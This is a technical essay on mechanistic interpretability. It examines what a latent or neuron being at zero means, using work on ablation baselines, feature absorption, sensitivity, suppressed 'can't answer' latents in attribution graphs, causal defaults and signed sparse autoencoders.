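The share of ablations that leave some token unchanged must be far higher than these figures. The Gemma-2-9B dictionary has 131,072 latents and activates about 32 of them on an average token, so a typical latent is zero on almost every token. The threshold for an effect is also low, at a thousandth of a standard deviation of the outcome, and Guo and colleagues designed this analysis after seeing their main results. The Llama figure comes from only 23 pairs. Still, the result gives clear reason not to infer from a latent's zero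 at one token that it played no part in the answer.

The problem almost disappears under mean ablation because the latent now moves from zero to its task average at the last token. This gives the probe a nonzero change to use, but it doesn't make the probe accurate. In Gemma-2-2B, the share of pairs where the probe predicted an effect in the wrong direction rose from 11% to 29%. Mean ablation is also a different intervention, because it adds a little of the latent's direction at a token where the latent never fires. Using a separate mean for each position would avoid this, since the mean at such a token is zero.

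The gradient estimates seem reliable enough for this comparison. When Guo and colleagues ablated single latents and found a nonzero effect, the gradient had predicted its sign in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe's score is low partly because they counted a prediction of zero as wrong.

Setting a latent to zero can produce an unnatural activation even though the latent is often zero, because a value that is common for one latent can be unusual in combination with the others. If an experimenter zeroes a latent for French text while latents for French verbs and accents stay on, the result may not resemble the activation of any real sentence. Guo and colleagues tested whether zero ablation moves activations in directions in which similar prompts already differ, and found that over 99% of the typical edit's length lay outside those directions. But each group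 of similar prompts had at most eleven prompts, which can differ in at most ten independent directions out of hundreds or thousands, so almost any edit would have failed this test.

### What "off" means for a neuron

An MLP layer builds its output in the same way as a dictionary's decoder. If a_i is the value of neuron i and w_i is the vector of its output weights, then

MLP(x) = a_1 w_1 + a_2 w_2 + … + b.

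A neuron at zero adds nothing to this sum, and zero-ablating a neuron subtracts a_i w_i, just as zero-ablating a latent subtracts f_i d_i. Whether zero is also a neuron's default state depends on how the neuron computes a_i from its score u, a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a bias.

A ReLU neuron and a latent in a ReLU dictionary both compute max(0, u). Neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU instead, which multiplies u by the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. SiLU, another smooth function, multiplies u by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

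| Score u | −5 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GELU | −0.000001 | −0.16 | 0 | 3.00 |
| SiLU | −0.033 | −0.27 | 0 | 2.86 |

A GELU or SiLU neuron outputs exactly zero only when u = 0, but it isn't off at that point, since raising u from 0 to 0.1 raises the output by about 0.05. It is off when u is very negative, where the output is close to zero and hardly responds to small changes in u.

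Most recent language models use gated neurons, which makes this worse. A SwiGLU neuron, as in the Llama models, computes two scores, u and v, from its input. Its output is SiLU(u) × v, where SiLU(u) acts as a gate on v. If u = −5 and v = 20, the gate is nearly closed, but the neuron still outputs −0.67. If u = 3 and v = 0, the gate is open but the output is exactly zero, and raising v to 1 would raise the output to 2.86. When the gate is open, the output can be positive or negative, depending on the sign of v. "Off" is therefore best understood as describing the gate, whose state can't be determined from the neuron's output alone.

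Coordinates of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, have no activation function. Each one is the sum of everything that earlier layers have written to it, and nothing keeps it at zero. In GPT-2, even the location of zero is partly a convention, because layers read the stream through a LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of all the coordinates from each of them. For example, the coordinates (3, −1, 4) have an average of 2, so the subtraction gives (1, −3, 2). Starting from (0, −4, 1) gives the same result. The first coordinate is 3 in one case and 0 in the other, yet every later computation is identical. Llama and Gemma models normalise without subtracting the average, so adding the same number to every coordinate would change their outputs, but their coordinates have no resting value either.

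### How arbitrary is zero for network components?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call zero "an arbitrary value to the model" and see no reason to expect it to be neutral for a component's activation. They nevertheless used zero in their main experiments, then checked whether that choice mattered. For six tasks and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, they found the 10% of units with the largest estimated effects on each of 1,000 examples. A task's circuit consists of the units that were in this top 10% on at least half of the examples. They ablated each circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on its own task and on the others. They did this with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the units, and separately with single MLP neurons.

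The two baselines gave mostly similar results. For heads and MLP blocks, the accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. For neurons, the correlation was 0.86 or 0.80, depending on the method for estimating effects. Li and Subramani also measured how much more accuracy the model loses from ablating a circuit than from ablating a random set of the same size. For neuron circuits, the difference was 49% of the original accuracy under both baselines with one method. With the other, it was 50% under zero ablation and 45% under mean ablation, and the gap was larger in the two Llama models.

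This is good evidence that their conclusions don't depend on the baseline, but weaker evidence that zero is neutral. The correlation would be just as high if zero ablation always did twice as much damage. The comparison with random sets also cancels out some of the harm from zeroing any neurons, because the random neurons are zeroed too.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, ablated increasing numbers of feature maps in convolutional image classifiers. Setting the maps to zero hurt performance less than setting them to their means, so the researchers used zero from then on. One would expect the opposite if zero were arbitrary and the mean were a safe middle value.

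Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson proposed in 2024, replaces a unit with whichever constant gives the lowest loss. This avoids attributing to the unit any harm that comes only from a badly chosen replacement. But the best constant may not be the unit's "off" state, or even close to any value the unit takes. Suppose a unit is 8 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, and later layers respond only to the amount by which it exceeds 5. They then receive 3 on 1% of tokens and 0 otherwise. If the loss is the squared error in what they receive, the optimal constant is 5.03, with an average loss of 0.0891, compared with 0.09 for zero.

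### How sparse neurons are

The case for treating latents differently from neurons also assumes that neurons are active much of the time, which can be false in ReLU networks. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) found that on average only about 3% of the MLP neurons in T5-Base, a ReLU language model, were nonzero on a given input. The dictionaries in Guo and colleagues' experiments are sparser, with about 0.25% of latents active per token in the one for Gemma-2-2B, but the premise that a unit is zero on most inputs holds for both.

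In one respect, the case for treating zero as the default is stronger for T5-Base's neurons than for latents. Designers penalise or cap the activity of latents, but nobody did this to the neurons, so the neurons' zeros are more informative about what the network does under ordinary training.

Marks and colleagues found circuits for verb agreement in Pythia-70M that explained most of the model's behaviour with fewer than 100 latents and error terms, but they needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. They warn that the error terms are large, which makes the comparison unfair. Another problem is that they use "neuron" for any coordinate of the activations they study, whether or not it follows a nonlinearity. Many of their neurons therefore have no "off" state, and a method that looks for a few important units is likely to do badly on them.

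MLP neurons after the nonlinearity do better. Li and Subramani cite *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora et al., 2026) for the claim that circuits of MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits of latents. They also compared the two in Gemma-2-2B, using an SAE at each of its 26 layers. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy more than ablating another task's circuit, and the difference was about the same for latents (28% of the original accuracy) and neurons (30%). The important latents tended to change from one example to the next, as did the important neurons, though latents recurred somewhat more often.

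The latent circuits were about a tenth of the size of the neuron circuits, with 226 latents on average against 2,242 neurons. Part of this difference comes from the selection rule. Li and Subramani took the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, but for latents they took the top 10% of only those whose value differed between the example and an altered version of it. Only 10,700 to 31,100 latents per example differed, so the lists of latents were roughly 8 to 22 times shorter from the start. It is still notable that so few latents did as much damage, but the comparison doesn't show that the same task needs ten times as many neurons.

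### A difference of degree, with one exception

For a ReLU network, latents and neurons differ in degree. A transcoder can have one latent for each MLP neuron, with the same input weights, bias and output weights as that neuron. This transcoder reproduces the MLP exactly, and each latent is zero exactly when its neuron is. If zero is the default for latents in general, it is also the default for these latents, and so for the neurons. Training normally produces a different transcoder, because the sparsity penalty favors fewer active latents. The trained latents will be zero more often and may be easier to name, but their zeros come from the same ReLU operation.

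A single neuron responds to many unrelated things, but this mainly makes its positive values hard to interpret and doesn't make neurons different in kind from latents. If a neuron fires reliably for Arabic text and also for legal citations, a positive value doesn't show which of the two is present, but a zero rules out both. Interference can make the zero unreliable. If the neuron also has negative weights for some third property, that property can keep it silent on Arabic text. The same can happen to a latent, since an encoder row can have negative weights too.

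An inactive GELU or SiLU neuron outputs a value near zero instead of exactly zero. The difference hardly matters when ablating one neuron but can matter when ablating many. A layer of Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 MLP neurons. If each were inactive at −0.03 and had an output vector of length 1 in a random direction, zeroing all of them would move the layer's output by about 2.9. Zeroing any number of silent latents does not change the output. This is an advantage of latents for large ablations, but it comes from the shape of the activation function, so ReLU neurons have it too.

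Residual-stream coordinates are the exception because they have no threshold and no range of inputs over which they stay constant. In models with LayerNorm, one can also shift their zero point without changing any later computation. The usual contrast between latents and a network's own units holds for these coordinates but is much weaker for MLP neurons.

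## Different reasons why a latent is at zero

A latent's cutoff turns many different scores into the same zero. To a researcher who sees only the latent's value, at least four situations look identical:

- The concept is absent, and nothing in the activation suggests it.
- The concept is present, but the latent's score is below its threshold or below the scores of other latents.
- The concept is present, but a more specific latent represents it, so the general latent stays silent. This is absorption.
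- The latent would have fired, but other active latents pushed its score down. This is suppression.

Missed thresholds and absorption are counterexamples to premise 2 of the argument for zero, which requires a latent to be zero only when its concept is absent. Suppression is a problem for premise 3 instead. A suppressed latent's concept may really be absent, but the latent is at zero because something acted on it, so zero isn't the value it would have if left alone. (A latent can also be silent because one with the opposite direction is active, which the next section covers.)

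### Thresholds and competition

TopK can set a latent to zero because other latents scored higher. Suppose a dictionary has no biases and four latents, whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each latent's score is how far the activation extends along its direction, and TopK keeps the two highest scores.

| Score | French | Dialogue | Legal | Numbers | Active latents |
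|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word in a French novel | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | French, dialogue |
| Word in a French contract | 3 | 0 | 6 | 5 | Legal, numbers |

Both activations contain the same amount of the French direction d, but the French latent is 3 in the novel and 0 in the contract. In the contract, the missing 3d ends up in the reconstruction error. Zero-ablating the French latent there changes nothing, but if the experimenter keeps the error, the later layers still receive all of the French direction.

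If the experimenter instead subtracts the legal latent's contribution from the contract activation and encodes the result, the French latent activates at 3. The two latents compete only inside the dictionary's encoder, so this doesn't show that the network's legal concept inhibits its French concept.

BatchTopK, a variant that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested in *A is for Absorption*, applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token. With a batch of two tokens and an average of two latents per token, it keeps the four highest scores. If the batch consists of the two French tokens, these scores are 6, 5, 3 and 3, so the French latent is on for both. If the contract token shares a batch with a token whose scores include 9 and 8, the four highest are 9, 8, 6 and 5, and the French latent is off. During training, a latent can therefore be zero because an unrelated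 text in the same batch has higher scores.

In these cases, a researcher can learn more from the score before the cutoff. The French latent's score is 3 in the French contract but would be 0 in an English one. This check can fail for absorption, because the encoder may have learned to lower that score.

### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

Absorption happens when one concept implies another. For example, the token "short" starts with S, as do many other tokens. An SAE with one latent for each concept has to use both latents on "short". If the latent for "short" also supplied the direction for "starts with S", the SAE could use that latent alone and leave the "starts with S" latent at zero.

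Chanin and colleagues prove that the penalty favours this. Let s be the network's direction for "starts with S" and t its direction for "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation is s for a token like "sun" and s + t for "short". A number δ between 0 and 1 measures how much absorption there is:

| | Encoder row | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Latent for "starts with S" | s − δt | s |
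| Latent for "short" | t | t + δs |

On "sun", the S latent is 1 and the "short" latent is 0, so the reconstruction is s. On "short", the S latent is 1 − δ and the "short" latent is 1, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)s + (t + δs) = s + t.

Both reconstructions are perfect for every δ, so the reconstruction loss does not depend on δ. But the sum of the two latents on "short" is 2 − δ. If "short" makes up 1% of tokens and other words that start with S make up 9%, the expected L1 falls from 0.11 without absorption to 0.10 with full absorption. Training therefore pushes δ towards 1, where the S latent fires for every S word except "short".

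This proof lets the decoder direction for "short" grow longer as δ rises, so it overstates the incentive for absorption in SAEs that keep every decoder direction at length 1. In such an SAE, the "short" latent has to rise to √(1 + δ²) to supply the same vector. The incentive is weaker but remains, because the sum on "short" still falls as δ rises, from 2 without absorption to about 1.41 with full absorption.

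With full absorption, the S latent's score on "short" is 1 − 1 = 0, the same as on a word that starts with T. A researcher therefore couldn't distinguish the two cases from the score alone.

In a small experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four known directions. When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one concept occurred only together with another, the SAE learned the absorbed solution.

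Varying the strength of the general concept led to partial absorption. The general latent was 1.00 when its concept occurred alone. When the specific concept was also present, the general latent was 0.22, and it fell to 0 if the general concept's strength dropped to 0.75. Some absorption also remained when the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time. So absorption can lower a latent's activation without making it zero, and a weak activation doesn't always mean the concept is weakly present.

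### The "starts with S" latent that is silent on "short"

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B. They prompted the model to give the first letter of a word, after showing it a few solved examples. They trained a linear probe, a logistic regression on the model's activations, to recognise each letter. The latents came from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on Gemma 2 models.

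In a layer 3 SAE with about 16,000 latents and a mean L0 of 59, latent 6510 looks like a "starts with S" latent. Its F1 score, which combines how often it is right when it fires with how many of the words starting with S it fires on, is 0.81. But it is at zero on "short", even though a probe detects the initial S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead.

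The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of latent 6510's. However, latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S words, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

To test whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues zero-ablated latents on "short" and measured the model's score for S minus its average score for the other letters. Ablating latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the S direction from latent 1085's decoder direction and ablated only what was left. If the model needed latent 1085 only to know which word it was reading, ablating the rest of the direction should still have lowered the score difference.

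Zero-ablating latent 6510 on "short" has no effect because the latent is already zero there. It would be wrong to conclude from this that the model doesn't use the word's first letter. Zeroing the latent to delete the concept "starts with S" would also leave that concept in place for "short".

### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues counted a token as a case of absorption if the probe classified its letter correctly, all the main latents for that letter were at zero, and one other latent that pointed slightly in the letter's direction had a much larger ablation effect than the rest. The absorption rate is the number of such tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser SAEs.

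They consider this an underestimate because the measure leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent still fires weakly. The measure also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the letter to the position where the model answers, so an ablation at the original word has little effect.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted the measure in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, to include partial and shared absorption and to work at every layer. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. In Gemma-2-2B, absorption scores were worst for the standard ReLU design and best for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of generality at once. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 made absorption worse for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka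 SAEs. A higher L0 reduced absorption.

The share of zeros due to absorption therefore depends on the dictionary's design, width and sparsity. Both measures test only first letters. Spelling may be unusually prone to absorption, because every latent for a specific word implies some first letter, while a concept like "sarcasm" may have few specific latents that always imply it.

Lowering a dictionary's L0 can make its positive values easier to interpret but its zeros less informative. Chanin and colleagues found that in dictionaries with a low L0, the latents for a word's first letter were usually right when they fired but missed many words. With a high L0, they missed fewer words but fired more often on the wrong ones.

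### How often latents miss text like their own examples

First letters are convenient because a researcher can check them automatically. Most concepts can't be checked this way, and a written description of a latent may be wrong or too broad. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) avoids descriptions by defining a latent's sensitivity as the probability that it fires on texts similar to those that activate it.

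For each latent, the researchers searched 2 million tokens of text and collected 15 short passages on which it fired. Ten had the highest activations, and five came from a sample weighted by activation. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to write ten new texts with the same property. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts on which it fires.

Tian and colleagues kept only latents that fired often enough to provide 15 passages and that still fired on at least 90% of their passages after these were cut to ten tokens on either side of the token where the latent fired. The second requirement makes sure that a failure on a new text isn't just due to the text being short. For their main analysis, they sampled 10,000 latents from a Gemma-2-2B dictionary of about a million, and 2,061 of the 10,000 met both requirements.

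Most of these latents had high sensitivity. 1,347 of them had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, meaning that a language model could use a description of the latent to predict well when it would fire. Even so, 82 of these (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (2%) fired on at most a fifth. Sensitivity correlated only weakly with the interpretability score (0.24) and almost not at all with how often a latent fires.

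A latent might stay at zero on a generated text because GPT-4.1-mini wrote a bad example. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed annotators a latent's original passages along with one more text, without saying where that text came from. The annotators rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of real activating passages. They judged only one of the 62 failed texts to be unrelated. Bad examples therefore don't explain most of the failures, at least by human standards of similarity.

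Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope dictionaries with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. It also fell with width in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared, including Matryoshka SAEs, and rose with L0.

How much a researcher learns from a zero depends on what they already know. Suppose a latent has a sensitivity of 0.86 and never fires without its concept. If the concept has a 50% chance of being present in some text, a zero reduces that chance to 12%. With a sensitivity of 0.2, it would only fall to 44%. For a concept as rare as the one in the earlier 2% example, a zero would add little at either sensitivity.

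These averages probably make zeros look more reliable than they are. The filters removed latents that are rare or need a long context, and most of the example passages came from a latent's strongest activations, where the concept should be easiest to detect. However, a latent with low sensitivity may be working correctly but tracking something narrower than the property people see in its examples.

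*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of such a mismatch in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them, although several latents seemed to promote that word. If a researcher labelled one of these latents "say 'during'", it would be at zero on some prompts where the model does say "during".

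### Suppressed latents and "can't answer"

Ameisen and colleagues also found that some latents are at zero because other latents suppress them. They trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 30 million latents on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

From such a dictionary, they draw an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead to the model's output on one prompt. Its nodes are the active latents, the prompt's tokens, the reconstruction errors and the possible next tokens. An edge from latent i to latent j has the weight

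f_i × w_ij,

where w_ij is the change in j's score per unit of i. Ameisen and colleagues keep the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed, so that the edges into a latent add up to its score.

The companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), uses this method to study why the model sometimes invents facts. Some latents are active when the assistant declines a question because it doesn't know the answer. General latents for user-assistant conversations switch these "can't answer" latents on, and latents for known people and things, or for questions with known answers, switch them off. So when a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "can't answer" latents are inactive and the model answers. When the user asks about Michael Batkin, an invented name, they are active and the model declines.

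Lindsey and colleagues also turned on latents for known answers in the question about Michael Batkin. This switched off the "can't answer" latents, and the model claimed that he plays chess. Changing the model's own activations thus had the effect that the graph predicts. This matters because a transcoder could in principle copy the model's outputs by a different mechanism.

A made-up "can't answer" latent with a simple score shows why the graph misses this cause. Let Q be 1 if a user has asked the assistant a question and 0 otherwise, and let K be 1 if the text is about a known person. The score is

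−1 + 5Q − 7K,

and a ReLU turns it into the latent's value.

| | Q | K | Score | "Can't answer" latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence in a novel | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Question about Michael Batkin | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Question about Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

In the novel, nothing activates the latent. In the question about Michael Jordan, Q raises its score by 5 and K lowers it by 7, so it stays at zero. An attribution graph for that question includes only active latents, so it has no node for this one. The latent for known people is active and may appear in the graph, but its edge of −7 can't, because the latent it leads to is missing. The graph can show how the model gets from "Michael Jordan" to "basketball", but not why it didn't decline to answer.

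Researchers can add an inactive latent to the graph by hand if they suspect it matters. Its incoming edges, +5 and −7, then show why it is off. But its outgoing edges are still zero, because their weights are multiples of the latent's activation. Researchers have to compare this case with one in which the latent is on to see how its being off affects the answer.

Paired prompts solve both problems. Ameisen and colleagues compared prompts about known and unknown people, and kept latents that were active in at least one prompt of a pair. The "can't answer" latent is active in the question about Michael Batkin, so it can be found there, and its activation provides a value to compare with. Setting the latent to 4 in the question about Michael Jordan measures the effect of its being at zero. This is the paired baseline from *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used here to find a latent as well as to measure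 its effect.

The drawback is that someone has to guess the right pair, because tens of millions of latents are inactive on any prompt and most of them are irrelevant. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for latents that are "one ablation away" from being active. That would include this latent, since removing the latent for known people turns it on.

The fixed weights between latents, which don't depend on the prompt, may not help either. Many of these weights are noise. Filtering them by keeping only pairs of latents that are often active together would discard suppressive connections, because a latent that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active at the same time.

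### When the usual value and the inertial value differ

We can write the case as two structural equations, which are equations that say what determines each variable. Let C be 1 if the "can't answer" latent is on, and A be 1 if the assistant tries to answer:

C := Q ∧ ¬K

A := Q ∧ ¬C

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The latent is on if there is a question and no known person, and the assistant answers if there is a question and the latent is off. For Michael Jordan, Q = 1 and K = 1, so C = 0 and A = 1. For Michael Batkin, Q = 1 and K = 0, so C = 1 and A = 0.

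Zero is the latent's statistical default, its most common value across text in general, because most text isn't a question to an assistant. If users' questions made up 2% of tokens and three quarters of them were about known people, the latent would be on only for the remaining quarter, or 0.5% of tokens.

Once a user has asked a question, however, the latent comes on unless something suppresses it, so its inertial default is on. The conflict remains even if the reference set contains only questions. The latent would still be off for 75% of them, because most are about known people.

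One could object that the question, Q, stimulates the latent, so off is its inertial default after all. Gallow (2018), in *Causation, Production, and Dependence*, treats the units in neuron diagrams this way, with silence as their default.

But in a footnote he suggests that whether a value is inertial may depend on the values of other variables. For example, someone's death normally isn't inertial, but it may be if we take for granted that their food is poisoned. Similarly, whether the "can't answer" latent is inertially on or off depends on whether we take the question for granted, as researchers normally do when they ask why the model answered it.

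### Tracing the cause through a silent latent

If the choice of default matters, it should affect what counts as a cause of the answer. Gallow's later theory gives precise rules for this. To trace a process from a cause, we compare each variable's actual value with the value it would take if we changed the variables feeding into it. The difference is a consequence, such as "C is 0 rather than 1". A consequence is deviant if the alternative is more of a default than the actual value, and default otherwise.

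The rules say how to continue:

- Trace the variables in causal order. Each new consequence must follow from changing all the traced variables that feed directly into it, not just one of them.
- Include every deviant consequence that the other rules allow.
- Leave out default consequences if you like. But after including one, include every consequence downstream of it until the branches have merged again.

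This gives two ways to trace a process. A productive process contains all and only the deviant consequences. A dependence process contains every consequence, and such a process connects a cause to an outcome exactly when the outcome would have been different without the cause. Either kind of process is enough for causation.

Michael Jordan is known (K is 1 rather than 0), so C is 0 rather than 1, which makes A 1 rather than 0. If C is off by default, "C is 0 rather than 1" is a default consequence. A productive process starting from K leaves out this consequence and never reaches A, because K affects A only through C in these equations. A dependence process includes it and reaches A, so K is a cause of the answer.

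Gallow gives an example with the same structure, in which a thief can steal some jewels because an accomplice has disabled the alarm. The alarm's silence is a default, but the accomplice still helped cause the theft.

If C is on by default given the question, then its being 0 rather than 1 is deviant, and a productive process has to include it. If not answering is also the default when C is on, the whole chain from K to A is productive. So K is a cause under either choice of default, but the type of process differs.

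An attribution graph resembles a productive process in which every latent is off by default, because it includes only the latents that are on. Gallow's theory suggests that this is a reasonable way to find some causes, but that a method limited to productive processes will miss others, including this one.

The choice of default can also change the verdict itself. Consider a hypothetical question about how to make a well-known nerve agent. The agent's name turns on a "harmful request" latent, H, and also suppresses C because the name is familiar. The assistant declines if either latent is on. With an unfamiliar name, H would have been off and C on, so the assistant would have declined anyway. Let N be 1 if the question contains the nerve agent's name and D be 1 if the assistant declines. With the question held fixed,

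H := N

C := ¬N

D := H ∨ C,

where ∨ means "or". If off is C's default, we can leave C out and trace a productive process from N to H to D, so the name caused the assistant to decline. If on is C's default, we have to include the fact that C is off. D must then follow from changing both H and C, but turning H off and C on leaves D at 1. The process stops, and the name did not cause the assistant to decline.

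Most people would probably say it did, which supports treating off as the default even though the latent would come on without suppression. But D combines two responses, "I don't know" and "I won't help". If we replace D with a variable for whether the assistant says it won't help, only H feeds into the new variable, and the name is a cause whichever value is C's default.

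## Negative values and opposite directions

A latent can also be zero because the activation points the opposite way along its decoder direction. ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK never output a negative value, so a latent with direction d can add d to the reconstruction but can't subtract it.

Latents can be sparse without a rule against negative values. *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) shows that each of the three functions solves a small optimisation problem with a penalty or limit on nonzero values and a separate rule against negative ones. For JumpReLU, let u be a latent's score, and suppose that any nonzero value adds a penalty of λ. Setting the latent to u then adds λ to the objective, while setting it to zero adds a squared error of u²/2. With λ = 2, the penalty is no larger than the error when |u| is at least 2. Scores of 3 and −3 both meet this condition, but the rule against negative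 values sets the latent to zero when the score is −3. Without that rule, the latent would still be zero whenever |u| is below 2.

### Splitting a signed quantity in two

Some quantities have two opposite directions and a neutral point between them. If u measures such a quantity along d, a standard dictionary needs two latents to represent it, one equal to max(u, 0) with direction d and one equal to max(−u, 0) with direction −d. Together they contribute

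max(u, 0) d + max(−u, 0)(−d) = u d.

At most one of the two latents is active on any token, so the pair adds no more to L0 or L1 than a single signed latent would. The only drawback is that the dictionary needs an extra latent.

Suppose u runs from cold to hot and every latent has a JumpReLU threshold of 1. The last column shows a latent that can go negative and has the same threshold on both sides of zero.

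| Sentence | u | "Hot" latent | "Cold" latent | Signed latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The soup is boiling | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| The soup is lukewarm | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The soup is on the table | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The soup is frozen | −6 | 0 | 6 | −6 |

The "hot" latent is zero on the last three sentences. On one, the activation contains no information about temperature, and on another it contains −6d, which later layers can use to rule out that the soup is hot. If the latent's concept is "hot", these zeros are correct, since none of the three soups is hot. But a researcher has to check the "cold" latent to tell these two states of the network apart.

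Splitting also affects ablations with a paired baseline. To explain why the model treats boiling and frozen soup differently, an experimenter might take the boiling-soup sentence and set the "hot" latent to its value on the frozen-soup sentence. This moves u from 5 to 0, which is neutral, but the two sentences differ by 11. The other 6 comes from the "cold" latent, which is zero on the boiling-soup sentence. Editing only the "hot" latent would therefore measure less than half of the difference.

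### Two dictionaries that keep the sign

AbsTopK keeps the k scores with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If four latents have scores of 4, 2, −5 and 0.5 and k is 2, TopK outputs (4, 2, 0, 0) and AbsTopK outputs (4, 0, −5, 0).

Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK, TopK and JumpReLU dictionaries on two layers of each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. On six tasks from SAEBench, it had the best score in 40 of 48 comparisons, tied in one and lost in seven. It won every comparison on spurious correlation removal, which tests whether ablating latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant cue such as gender. Its scores on that task were 0.18 to 0.35, against 0.14 to 0.27 for TopK. But the scores have no error bars, and some of its wins on other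 tasks were by only 0.01.

They also used latents to steer models towards safer answers. On Qwen3-4B at layer 18, AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety benchmark, from 17.0 to 81.3. Accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell from 77.3 to 75.9. TopK reached 78.2 on HarmBench and 75.2 on MMLU. A direction computed from labelled examples, as the difference between two averages, reached 80.6 and 75.8.

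These results suggest that signed latents are useful, but not that their positive and negative values have opposite meanings. As evidence of opposite meanings, Zhu and colleagues show one latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that classical sparse coding has always allowed negative coefficients, and they add them to the gated SAE. A gated SAE decides whether a latent is on separately from how strong it is. In their version, the encoder first measures how far the activation lies along the latent's direction, starting from the decoder bias:

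t = d · (x − b_dec).

It then computes a gate score π = αt + β, with learned α and β. The latent is positive if π is above a threshold δ⁺, negative if π is below −δ⁻, and exactly zero in between. When the latent is nonzero, its size depends on t, and neither threshold is subtracted.

They tested this on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, at the MLP output, the attention output and the residual stream of a middle layer. A signed dictionary with 16,384 latents did about as well as an ordinary gated SAE with 32,768. At a mean L0 of 64, the fraction of variance it explained differed from the gated SAE's by −0.008 to +0.022, and its share of dead latents, which never fire, was 35 to 82 percentage points lower. Depending on the model and location, between 8% and 77% of the signed latents took both positive and negative values often enough to measure.

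### What zero means on a signed axis

A signed temperature latent distinguishes "The soup is frozen" from "The soup is on the table", but a value of zero can still mean several things. The latent could be zero on "The soup is lukewarm", which gives a temperature near the midpoint of the axis. It could also be zero on "The soup is on the table", where the soup has a temperature but the sentence gives no evidence about it, and on "The theorem is false", where temperature is irrelevant. The concept of temperature is clearly absent only in the theorem example.

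This assumes that the latent's two sides are the ends of one axis, which seems to be rare. Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 latents that fired on both sides and gave two language models twelve excerpts from each side, without saying which side was which. Each model classified the two sets as opposites, from the same domain, or unrelated. Of the 135 latents on which the models agreed, only two (1.5%) were labelled opposites and 64% were labelled unrelated, about the same as for sides taken at random from different latents (65%). The unrelated share was similar for AbsTopK latents (59%) and for pairs of ordinary gated latents with nearly opposite directions (63%).

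Agreement between the judges was moderate, and they failed to see a relation a quarter of the time when both sets came from the same side of one latent. Both judges could at least partially interpret both sides of only 36% of the latents. But these problems should affect the random pairs too, and the two sides of signed latents were judged related no more often than the random pairs were.

Training might pair unrelated concepts because the reconstruction error depends on the angle between their directions, not on whether a person would call them opposites. Suppose two equally common concepts never occur together, and their directions have a cosine of c, which is zero or negative. If they share one signed latent, the best shared direction misses a fraction (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. This fraction is zero if the directions are exactly opposite and half if they are at right angles. Training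 therefore favours opposite directions, but if the dictionary has too few latents, it may also pair directions that are not exactly opposite, because this leaves room for another concept.

For many signed latents, zero means only that neither of two unrelated things is present strongly enough. One of the few exceptions is a latent in Pythia-1B that contrasts concrete, countable nouns with abstract plural ones. Even for this latent, a zero on a verb presumably means that the contrast doesn't apply.

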